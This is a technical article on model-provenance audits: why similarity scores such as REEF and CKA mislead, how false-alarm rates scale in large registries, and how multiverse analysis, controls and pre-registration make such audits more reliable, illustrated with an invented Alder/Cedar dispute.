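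REEF scores disagree even when researchers compare the same two models. Zhang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both used REEF to compare Llama-2-7b with a 1.3-billion-parameter model made by cutting down Llama-2-7b and training it further. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.971, which is strong evidence of descent. Tang and colleagues report 0.424, which falls on the "unrelated" side of the threshold.

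The two calculations must differ in some step, possibly normalisation. When Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) reproduced REEF in *Beyond QA Matching*, they divided each unit's centred activations by their standard deviation, which they describe as REEF's convention. The formula for CKA does not include this step, and without it a few dominant dimensions would determine the score.

Using a fixed layer number may also make REEF look more specific to descent than it is. Layer 18 is 64 per cent of the way through a model with 28 layers, such as Qwen2.5-7b, but only 38 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5-14b, which has 48. Fine-tuned models usually have as many layers as their parent, so a fixed layer number compares the two at the same relative depth, but it compares many unrelated models at different relative depths.

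Software faults can also distort similarity scores. In *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025), REEF produced nearly the same pattern of scores for a fine-tuned copy, a smaller model of the same family and an unrelated model. The paper also reports that REEF's code did not reliably read the file format in which most developers now publish weights, so this result may be weak evidence about the method itself.

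### Inflated scores and real similarity

Two errors can make an unrelated model look like a descendant. The first is that ordinary CKA scores are inflated when there are few inputs and many dimensions, which debiasing corrects. The inflation was much smaller in the real models than in the random vectors that scored 0.976, probably because the models' vectors vary mainly along a few directions. Debiasing lowered the average score for unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646.

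The other error is to assume that models are similar only if one descends from the other. The remaining 0.646 is a reasonably accurate measurement of how alike the models are on these inputs, so neither a better estimator nor more inputs can lower it. Calibrating against shuffled inputs does not solve the problem either, for the reasons given earlier.

Unrelated image networks can also have highly similar representations, and shared text doesn't complicate the comparison. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that two networks which differ only in their random starting weights have a CKA above 0.9 near the output. Neither network descends from the other, but an audit using a threshold of 0.5 or even 0.9 would classify them as related.

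Kolling and colleagues also scored each image. They listed its similarities to all the other images in each network, then took the cosine between the two lists. About 710 of 10,000 test images scored below 0.85, and the two networks gave different answers on most of these. A descendant might agree with its parent even on such images, which would make them more useful than the rest for tracing origin, but Kolling and colleagues did not test this.

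Because CKA ignores rotations, it also discards some evidence that is more specific to descent, namely whether two models use the same coordinate system. Fine-tuned models tend to inherit their base model's coordinate system, while separately trained models would not be expected to share one. Zhang and colleagues used this evidence in their first experiment. They trained a linear classifier on Llama-2-7b's vectors at layer 18 to separate true answers from false ones, then applied it unchanged to other models. Its accuracy was 80 per cent on Llama-2-7b, 74 to 76 per cent on four derived models, and 45 to 51 per cent on four unrelated ones, where guessing would give about 50.

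A classifier trained on the original model's representations needs vectors of the same width, so an auditor cannot apply it to a narrower model made from the original. This was one reason for the move to CKA. A classifier that transfers is still better evidence of inherited weights than a high CKA, but a failure to transfer is only weak evidence against inheritance.

### Shared training data

A similarity score can also reflect a real relationship other than descent. Wu, Zhao and Chen (*TokenPrint*, 2026) measured how the similarity between 32 open-weight models varies with their documented relationships. They gave each model 250 prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a capital city. For each prompt, they converted the vector near the end of the network into a list of the 20 most likely next tokens. The score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the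 number on either, averaged over prompts.

Models with the same tokeniser can share tokens for reasons unrelated to the prompt. To estimate this, Wu and colleagues compared one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt, using 200 random mismatches per pair of models. Subtracting this mismatched-input baseline from the raw score gives the excess:

excess = average overlap on the same prompt − average overlap on different prompts

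The baseline averaged 0.089 for models with the same tokeniser and 0.054 for models with different ones.

| Relationship | Pairs | Raw score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training text but separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Different sizes within one lineage | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
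| No known relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The three pairs in the first row are Pythia models of different sizes, which were trained on the same text but share no weights. They were at least as similar as models that inherited weights. The subtraction also left an excess of 0.17 for models with no documented relationship. It removes agreement that does not depend on the prompt, but it leaves the agreement between competent models on facts such as the capital of France.

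The comparison between the first two rows exaggerates the problem somewhat. The fine-tuned models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained extensively on the output of its reasoning model R1. Ordinary instruction tuning changes a model less. Qwen2.5-32B and its Instruct version had a raw score of 0.81, the highest in the study. A very high score is therefore still good evidence of a close relationship, but a middling score could come from heavily modified weights or shared data.

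Three pairs from one family could also be a special case, so Wu and colleagues tested models from other projects trained on the same public text collection, the Pile. At the output, GPT-NeoX-20B and the recurrent network RWKV each had an excess of 0.43 with Pythia models, as Pythia models did with one another. Cerebras-GPT, which has a different tokeniser and comes from another organisation, had 0.35. Pairs with no documented relationship had 0.15. Shared knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because similarity between two sizes of Pythia appeared within the first 1 per cent of training, when the models could answer almost none of the factual prompts.

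Tang and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7b and Qwen2.5-7b as unrelated because neither inherited the other's weights. But they are successive generations from one developer, who may well have reused training text. Their similarity is therefore a false positive in a dispute about stolen weights, but it might be relevant evidence in a dispute about training data. An auditor has to say which relationship the audit is about before calling any two models unrelated.

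### Why good ranking is compatible with a bad threshold

REEF does much better at ranking candidates than at classifying them with the 0.5 threshold. Zeng and colleagues collected 34 models, including 22 whose direct parent is publicly documented, and compared each of the 22 with up to 19 possible parents, which gave 411 pairs. REEF's AUC, the probability that a true parent pair scores higher than a random non-parent pair, was 0.951 across all non-parent pairs and 0.968 when the non-parent pairs were limited to models from different families.

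Most of the 389 non-parent pairs are easy to rule out because 337 of them combine models from different families. Based on the two AUC values, REEF's AUC was only about 0.84 against the other 52, which mostly pair models from the same family. REEF usually finds the right family and often the right parent, ranking the documented parent first for 15 of the 22 models and among the top three for 21.

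In *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, Radwan (2026) found the same limit in image models. CKA calibrated against shuffled pairings distinguished models of the same family from unrelated ones with an AUC of 0.92, and 200 images were enough to reach 0.916. But all three attempts to reconstruct the full family tree from the scores did poorly, with results below 0.5. Radwan concludes that the method identifies broad groups of related architectures, not exact ancestry.

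These results do not contradict those of Tang and colleagues. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on where they lie relative to 0.5. In Tang and colleagues' larger test, REEF averaged 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated ones. Suppose that both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. Then

AUC = Φ( (0.889 − 0.728) / (σ√2) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. An AUC of 0.95, as in Zeng and colleagues' reproduction, requires a σ of 0.069. The error rates for any threshold follow from these three numbers.

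| Threshold | Unrelated pairs flagged | Related pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.95% | almost none |
| 0.81 | 12% | 13% |
| 0.89 | 1% | 51% |

Only about one unrelated pair in 2,000 would fall below a threshold of 0.5, so finding none among 672 is unsurprising even for a method that ranks pairs well. An auditor could choose a better threshold, but the table shows that lowering false alarms to 1 per cent would mean missing half of the descendants. The best threshold also changes with the models, inputs and normalisation, as the published scores for unrelated models show. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their averages as reference ranges for a pool of models, not as thresholds for judging a single pair.

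### Rival methods

Nearly all the studies that criticise REEF also propose a replacement, which gives the researchers a reason to present REEF unfavourably. Zeng and colleagues also have a rival method, but they found that REEF was the best of the earlier methods they reproduced, so their evidence in its favour carries extra weight.

Tang and colleagues' method, TrFP, measures how strongly each layer changes the vector for each input, how that strength differs from the previous layer's, and how far the vector has moved since the start. With the same 0.5 threshold, it correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Two weight-based measures also correctly classified every unrelated pair they could be applied to, but missed 6 and 8 per cent of the related pairs.

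Zeng and colleagues' method compares how two models' probabilities for four answer options change when a question is reworded slightly. Using the 25 questions to which both models responded most strongly, it ranked the documented parent first in all 22 cases. With 30 questions it did so in 20 cases, and with 100 in 19. They chose 25 in advance, but the perfect result still depends on keeping the number of questions within a narrow range.

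Like REEF's results, a rival method's published results may not hold for other models. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies CKA to changes in attention when one word of a prompt changes, and reports scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. When Tang and colleagues ran the same method on their own pool, unrelated pairs averaged 0.751, and the method correctly classed only 29 per cent of them as unrelated at a threshold of 0.5. TrFP's perfect score deserves similar caution until researchers unconnected with TrFP test it on models they have chosen themselves.

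### False accusations in a large registry

Even a very accurate test produces many false accusations when an auditor searches a large collection. Suppose a registry holds N models and one of them is the source of a suspect model. Let f be the probability that the test flags an unrelated model and s the probability that it flags the true source. Then

expected false accusations = f(N − 1)

chance that a flagged model is the source ≈ s / ( s + f(N − 1) )

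The table uses a registry of 10,000 models and assumes that the test always catches the true source.

| False-alarm rate f | False accusations per search | Chance that a flagged model is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

In the example above, REEF with a threshold of 0.89 has an f of 1 per cent and an s of about one half, so the chance that a flagged model is the source falls to 0.5 per cent. If the registry's operator instead compares every model with every other, there are about 50 million pairs, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 50,000 false accusations.

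Published tests are too small to show that false-alarm rates are low enough for a search of 10,000 models. TrFP raised no false alarms in 672 pairs of unrelated models. If those pairs were independent, this would rule out a false-alarm rate above about 0.45 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which still allows up to about 45 false accusations per search. The pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 14 source models, so the true limit is higher. For a 95 per cent chance of no false accusations in a search, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0005 per cent. Showing that a test is this accurate would take about 600,000 independent unrelated pairs without a false alarm.

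A search can still be useful for shortening the list of candidate parents. REEF placed the true parent among the top three of up to 19 candidates in 21 of 22 cases, and an auditor can then examine those three by other means. Zeng and colleagues warn that similarity scores can lead to unsupported accusations and recommend combining them with documentation, licences, release dates and human review.

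A flagged model is much more likely to be the source if other evidence had already singled it out. If documents or release dates suggest a 50 per cent probability that a particular model is the source, a test with f = 1 per cent and s = 50 per cent raises that probability to 98 per cent when it flags the model. But f then has to be the error rate for models like the suspect. If the suspect's developer used much of the same training data as the owner, an error rate measured on models with little in common will be too low, and so will the estimated risk of a false accusation.

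## How to check and report a similarity result

An auditor can avoid picking the inputs, pooling method and similarity measure that give a convenient answer by listing the defensible options in advance, running all of them, and reporting how much the conclusion depends on the choice. Researchers call this multiverse analysis. It comes from psychology, where many published findings had failed to replicate and methodologists suspected that undisclosed analysis choices were partly to blame.

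### How the method arose

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, introduced the method by reanalysing a study of fertility and women's attitudes. The original researchers had reported that fertile women were less religious if they were single and more religious if they were in a relationship. They had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counts as single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. collected alternatives to these choices, mostly from the same group's other papers, and combined them into 120 versions of the study's first dataset and 210 of its second.

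The original p-value for religiosity in the first dataset was 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 versions of the analysis gave a value below 0.05. In the second dataset, 88 of 210 did. Much of the variation came from one ambiguous answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner". The result for social attitudes was nearly always significant when women who gave this answer were counted as single, and never when they were counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the need to choose between the two and cut the number of versions to a third.

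Experts also differ this much in practice. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) reports a project in which seventy teams used brain scans of the same 108 people to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions. No two teams used the same workflow. Eighty-four per cent of the teams found support for one hypothesis, about 6 per cent for each of three others, and between 21 and 37 per cent for each of the remaining five. On average, 20 per cent of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50 per cent. Some teams reached opposite conclusions even though their maps of brain activity were highly correlated.

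Readers seldom see such alternatives. Researchers sometimes hide unwelcome results, but they also omit analyses for other reasons. For *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020) interviewed researchers about analyses they had run but left out of nine published studies. Of the reasons they gave, 29 per cent concerned getting the desired result, 31 per cent were a belief that the omitted analysis was incorrect, and 31 per cent were social constraints, such as a co-author's wishes. An honest auditor can therefore still mislead readers by reporting only the analyses that seem right afterwards.

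### A procedure for an audit

1. Write the claim as a comparison, and name the result that would count against it. "Models S and P are similar" can hardly fail. "S is more similar to P than unrelated models of the same size and generation are" fails if S scores within their range.
2. List the decisions, the defensible options for each, and a reason for each option.
3. Remove combinations that are invalid or that answer a different question.
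4. Choose the controls, the rule that turns each score into a verdict, and the rule for the overall conclusion.
5. Fix all of this in a dated document before computing any score between the models in question.
6. Run every remaining combination.
7. Report the share that support the claim and the choices that reverse it.

The listing, filtering and running steps follow the outline by Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, a guide for computational social science. They add that some combinations fail to run and that papers usually leave these out. In a similarity audit, a combination could fail because one model's context window is too short for the longest texts. The auditor should list the failures, since dropping them changes which inputs or settings the conclusion covers.

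The choice of measure and the choice of inputs are worth checking for almost any similarity result. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven models of about 7 billion parameters using four measures that have the same invariances. The measures' similarity patterns had an average rank correlation of only 0.35 on common-sense questions and 0.65 on programming tasks. The correlation between patterns from the two kinds of input was 0.34.

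Many of the combinations take little extra computation. Running the models is the slow part, and one run is enough for every pooling method, layer and measure if the auditor stores each token's vector at every layer. For 1,000 texts of 100 tokens, with 4,096 units at 16 bits, these vectors take up about 0.8 gigabytes per layer. A new input set, prompt or numerical precision requires a new run. When the full grid is too large, Linde and colleagues recommend a small set of the most important combinations, which researchers should preregister because selecting them is also discretionary.

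The auditor can give both parties a hash of the plan, a short code computed from its text, to show that nobody changed the plan later. Any edit to the text would change the code. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, built this step into a platform for AI agents that analyse brain scans. A "commitment card" fixes the question, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success and failure before the analysis, and afterwards a "claim card" records the claim, its scope and the checks it passed and failed.

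### Measuring the influence of each decision

Counting the analyses that support a result does not show which decision caused the others not to support it. Researchers often fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the decisions, but a regression without interaction terms misses decisions that matter only in combination. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called DECIDE that compares the outcomes directly.

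Let f be the outcome of one complete set of choices. To measure the influence of decision i, hold all the other choices fixed, compute the variance of f over the options for i, and average this over every possible setting of the other choices:

total effect of i = average over the other choices of [ variance of f over the options for i ]

Averaging before taking the variance gives the main effect, which is the part that does not depend on the other choices:

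main effect of i = variance over the options for i of [ average of f over the other choices ]

Their example has three decisions with two options each. Switching either of the first two changes a model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, but whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the option chosen for the other. Switching the third always changes accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. The total effect is (0.05/2)² = 0.000625 for each of the first two decisions and (0.04/2)² = 0.0004 for the third. But the first two each have a main effect of zero, so a simple regression gives them no importance.

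The same thing happened in a well-known multiverse analysis of whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier. The choice of whether to log-transform storm damage had the third-largest total effect of seven decisions (1.035), but its main effect was only 0.001.

An auditor may care more about a rare reversal than about typical variation, so Rewolinski and colleagues allow other formulas in place of the average and the variance. In an artificial example with twelve decisions, one decision had no effect in 98.4 per cent of comparisons but lowered accuracy by 30 points in the rest. It ranked last by average variance and first by the largest range.

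For a similarity audit, f should be the verdict, or the suspect model's rank among comparison models, instead of the raw score. CKA and mutual k-NN have different scales, so with raw scores the choice of measure would look influential even if it never changed a conclusion. Some settings, such as the neighbourhood size k in mutual k-NN, exist only under certain options. DECIDE computes the influence of such a setting only over the part of the multiverse where it applies, and reports how large that part is.

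The results depend on which options the analyst lists. Suppose a decision has two options, one of which reverses a verdict coded as 1 or 0. The variance of the verdict across the options is 0.25. If the analyst adds eight near-copies of the option that leaves the verdict unchanged, the variance falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, although the other option still reverses the verdict. The range stays at 1, so both the variance and the range are worth reporting.

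### Objections to counting analyses

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman value multiverse analysis for criticising a result but doubt that it can establish one. Gelman also co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced the method.

Analysis options are rarely equally sensible. Rohrer and colleagues describe a multiverse in political science whose results varied widely, but a critic showed that most of the variation came from models that nobody could justify for the question. Similarly, in the seventy-team project, seven teams' maps for two hypotheses ran opposite to the majority's, and at least four of these teams had used a model that did not properly separate the effect of interest from general brain activity. Pooling the results statistically does not help by itself, because a multiverse analysis assumes that every pipeline is correct, as *Statistical inference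 for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out.

Two sensible options can measure different things. For example, averaging a comment's tokens and taking the last token of a prompt about its emotion measure the model at different stages of the task. If the claim concerns only one stage, the option that measures the other does not belong in the grid. If it concerns both, the auditor should report two sets of results.

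The analyses are also not independent, since they reuse the same models and inputs. Suppose linear CKA supports a claim and mutual k-NN does not. Adding the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centred data, raises the share of supporting analyses from half to two thirds without adding any evidence. Readers still tend to treat the most frequent result as the most probable, an error that Rohrer and colleagues, citing earlier work, call the illusion of probability.

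An average can also hide a clear pattern. Chen and colleagues tested whether schizophrenia affects connections between brain networks more than connections within them. The hypothesis held in 12 of 24 analyses, and the result depended on how the analyst defined a connection. It held in every analysis that used either of two common correlation coefficients, and in none that used partial correlation or mutual information.

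For these reasons, the share of analyses that support a claim describes the grid and is not the probability that the claim is true. Knowing which options reverse the result is more informative, if readers can see each option and reject the ones they find indefensible. Even then, researchers may disagree. Rohrer and colleagues describe two groups that ran multiverse analyses on the same surveys of teenagers. One concluded that any link between technology use and well-being was small, while the other, which looked at social media and girls, found a substantial negative link.

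### Controls and the errors they catch

A similarity result can be the same under every setting in the grid and still be wrong, because varying the settings does not reveal an error that all of them share. Each of the controls below detects a different error.

| Control | Error it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairings of inputs | A score that is high by chance, because of width, few inputs or a search over layers | Similarity that arises because both models read the same text |
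| Untrained networks | Similarity that comes from the architecture and the inputs alone | Similarity that any training would produce |
| Unrelated trained models | Similarity that capable models share anyway | Shared training data, unless some comparison models have it too |
| Known relatives | A test too insensitive to detect a real relationship | Changes larger than, or different from, those in the known relatives |
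| Resampled inputs | A result that depends on a few particular inputs | A different source of inputs |
| Matched relative depth | An advantage from searching more layers | A depth that suits one model better than another |
| Behavioural or causal test | Similarity in activity that the model does not use | Behaviour that the test does not cover |

The failure of fixed provenance thresholds shows that unrelated trained models are the most important control for a claim about origin. They also let the auditor calculate a false-alarm rate. If the suspect is unrelated and otherwise like the m comparison models, each of the m + 1 models is equally likely to score highest. An auditor who flags the suspect only when it scores highest therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1/(m + 1), and needs at least 19 comparison models to bring that rate down to 5 per cent. The formula fails if the comparison models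 are older, smaller or trained on less similar data than the suspect.

The usual bootstrap inflates neighbour overlap and RSA because it draws inputs with replacement, so some appear more than once. In every model, copies of the same input are each other's nearest neighbours and have zero distance between them. Drawing random halves of the inputs without replacement avoids this, as long as the auditor also halves k.

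An auditor can test causally whether two models use the same representation of a property by removing that property from both models' activations, as in amnesic probing. If they do, the removal should impair both models on the same inputs.

### What pre-registration caught and missed

Khaous and Wisniewski registered ten predictions for their vowel study and published the outcome of each. Five were wrong, four were only partly right, and they never tested the other. Without the register, they could easily have presented surprising results as ones they had expected.

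The plan also helped the researchers recognise a spurious correlation. An early analysis found a correlation of about −0.9 between the number of vowel categories in a sample and how much the scores varied, but only because both changed with the number of rows in the data. A protocol written three days earlier had specified a test with the number of rows held fixed, and that test found no such correlation. The researchers later noticed that two models in their "self-supervised" group had learned from transcriptions. They left the group as registered because changing it after seeing the results was the practice they were criticising.

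Pre-registration did not catch errors in the code. Inconsistent pooling made an effect in one language look four times its true size, and that inflated effect was the paper's main motivation for six weeks. A test suite passed because it contained no tests. Rounding caused another error in untrained networks, whose vectors can be so nearly parallel that their cosine distances are about 10⁻⁶. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a distance that small is only about 17 times the gap between adjacent numbers, and rounding can change which of two distances is larger. Recomputing in double precision changed 698 of 5,985 scores by more than 0.00001, and one rose from 0.794 to 0.891. The same error could occur in strongly anisotropic language models.

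An automated check can miss the same mistakes as the analysis it reviews. In the schizophrenia study, an AI agent counted every significant result as support for the hypothesis, even when the effect was in the wrong direction, so the hypothesis looked almost universally true. The platform's automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code and the outputs.

Outsiders must also be able to verify a registration. Khaous and Wisniewski wrote two of their predictions in a plan without a version history, so nobody else can check when those predictions were written. Steegen et al. point out that registering a single analysis prevents researchers from choosing it to fit the data, but does not show whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer. An auditor should therefore register the whole grid of analyses.

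### An invented audit

The companies, models and numbers in this example are invented. The owner of a language model called Alder believes a competitor made a model called Cedar by shrinking Alder and training the result further. The competitor says it trained Cedar from scratch. Cedar's layers are narrower than Alder's, so the auditor cannot compare the weights directly.

The auditor states the claim as "Cedar scores higher on similarity to Alder than any of 20 unrelated models of similar size and age". An analysis counts against the claim if any of the 20 scores at least as high as Cedar. The auditor plans 12 analyses, which combine two input sets (1,000 general questions and 1,000 pieces of code), two pooling methods and three measures. All of them use the layer halfway through each model, 16-bit weights and no chat formatting. The auditor will call the claim "supported" if all 12 analyses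 support it, "conditional" if all the analyses on one input set support it but some on the other do not, and "not supported" otherwise.

Each cell gives Cedar's similarity to Alder, then the highest score among the unrelated models, and whether the analysis supports the claim.

| Measure | Pooling | General questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA | Mean | 0.93 / 0.81, yes | 0.88 / 0.84, yes |
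| Debiased CKA | Last token | 0.90 / 0.79, yes | 0.74 / 0.80, **no** |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | Mean | 0.61 / 0.44, yes | 0.52 / 0.47, yes |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | Last token | 0.55 / 0.40, yes | 0.39 / 0.42, **no** |
| RSA | Mean | 0.87 / 0.76, yes | 0.79 / 0.82, **no** |
| RSA | Last token | 0.84 / 0.73, yes | 0.66 / 0.75, **no** |

Eight of the 12 analyses support the claim, including all six on general questions, so the verdict is "conditional". The auditor then codes each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0 and applies DECIDE. The variance over all 12 analyses is 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222. Changing the inputs reverses the answer in four of the six pairs of analyses, and each of those four pairs has a variance of 0.25. The total effect of the inputs is therefore 4 × 0.25/6 = 0.167, or 75 per cent of the overall variance.

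| Decision | Total effect | Main effect | Where switching changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 75% | 50% | 4 of 6 pairs |
| Pooling | 38% | 13% | 2 of 6 pairs |
| Measure | 25% | 6% | 1 of 4 sets of three |

The total effects add up to more than 100 per cent because each interaction counts towards the total effect of every decision involved in it. The choices of pooling method and similarity measure matter only for code.

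The controls help to interpret the four failures. Alder's similarity to Cedar is well above the shuffled level, but so is its similarity to all 20 unrelated models, so exceeding that level is not evidence of descent here. Untrained copies of both architectures score below every trained model. On random halves of the inputs, nine of the cells give the same verdict at least 95 times out of 100, but the three with mean-pooled code do so only 74 to 86 times.

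As planned, the auditor also tested three models known to be cut-down versions of Alder. Two pass all 12 analyses. The third, which its developer trained further on code, fails the three that use code and the last token. Since a real descendant can fail those three analyses, Cedar's failures on them are weak evidence against descent. But all three known descendants pass the analysis that uses RSA and mean-pooled code, which Cedar narrowly fails, so that failure still counts against the claim that Cedar descends from Alder.

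The auditor found no comparison models trained on Alder's data and ran no causal test. The published sentence could read:

"In 8 of 12 planned analyses at half depth, Cedar was more similar to Alder than any of 20 unrelated models was. These 8 were all six analyses on general questions and two of the six on code. The result is consistent with Cedar being descended from Alder, but it does not rule out shared training data."

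The auditor should not write that Cedar is a copy, or that the probability of descent is 67 per cent. The auditor should report the code results even though a known descendant also failed some of those tests, and should report the descendant's failures too.

### What to report

Several items on this list come from Khaous and Wisniewski's checklist. They wrote some of these only after making the mistakes the items would have prevented.

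- The claim, the result that would have counted against it, and the date and hash of the plan.
- The exact version of each model, and the numerical precision of its weights and of the distance calculations.
- The full list of inputs or categories, the rule for including them and any grouping. A summary such as "1,000 questions" is not enough to repeat the analysis.
- The prompt, any chat formatting, and who or what wrote the text.
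- The pooling rule, and any clipping, centring or scaling, in the order in which the auditor applied them.
- The layers, their relative depth, and whether the auditor searched for the best one.
- The measure with all its settings, such as the distance, the estimator, and k with the number of inputs.
- The chance level, and the scores of named comparison models and known relatives under the same settings.
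- The result of every planned combination, including failures, and every departure from the plan.
- Who proposed each option, and who paid for the audit.

If some inputs must stay secret so that nobody can tune a model to them, the auditor can publish their hash and let an independent reviewer inspect them.

### When the audited party picks the settings

Sometimes the company under audit supplies the similarity report, or grants access only if the auditor uses the company's inputs and prompts. In the invented case, each side could publish a result that is true but misleading. Cedar's owner could choose code and the last token and report that, under three different measures, at least one unrelated model was closer to Alder than Cedar was. Alder's owner could choose general questions and report that all six analyses indicated that Cedar descended from Alder.

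Choosing among settings also raises the error rate. With 20 comparison models, one planned analysis has a 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, chance of wrongly flagging an unrelated model. An accuser who ran 12 independent analyses and published the most damaging one would have a 1 − (20/21)¹² = 44 per cent chance of wrongly flagging it. Real analyses of the same models are not independent, so the figure would be lower, but still above 4.8 per cent unless all 12 always agreed.

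The auditor should obtain a fixed copy of the model, or at least its hash, before drawing the inputs. A plan registered by the audited company is not enough, because the company has the model and can try settings privately before registering the plan.

*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can selectively add or omit analyses even in a multiverse, and proposes collecting the options from many people. In a dispute, both companies and an independent specialist could each submit a list of options with reasons. The auditor would remove only invalid options and report the results separately for each list, so that neither company could change the overall share by submitting many near-copies of a favourable setting.

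If the company refuses these terms, the auditor can still report the result from the company's settings, but should say in the same sentence that the company chose them. Such a result shows that at least one analysis is favourable, which is not enough to say that the model passed an audit.
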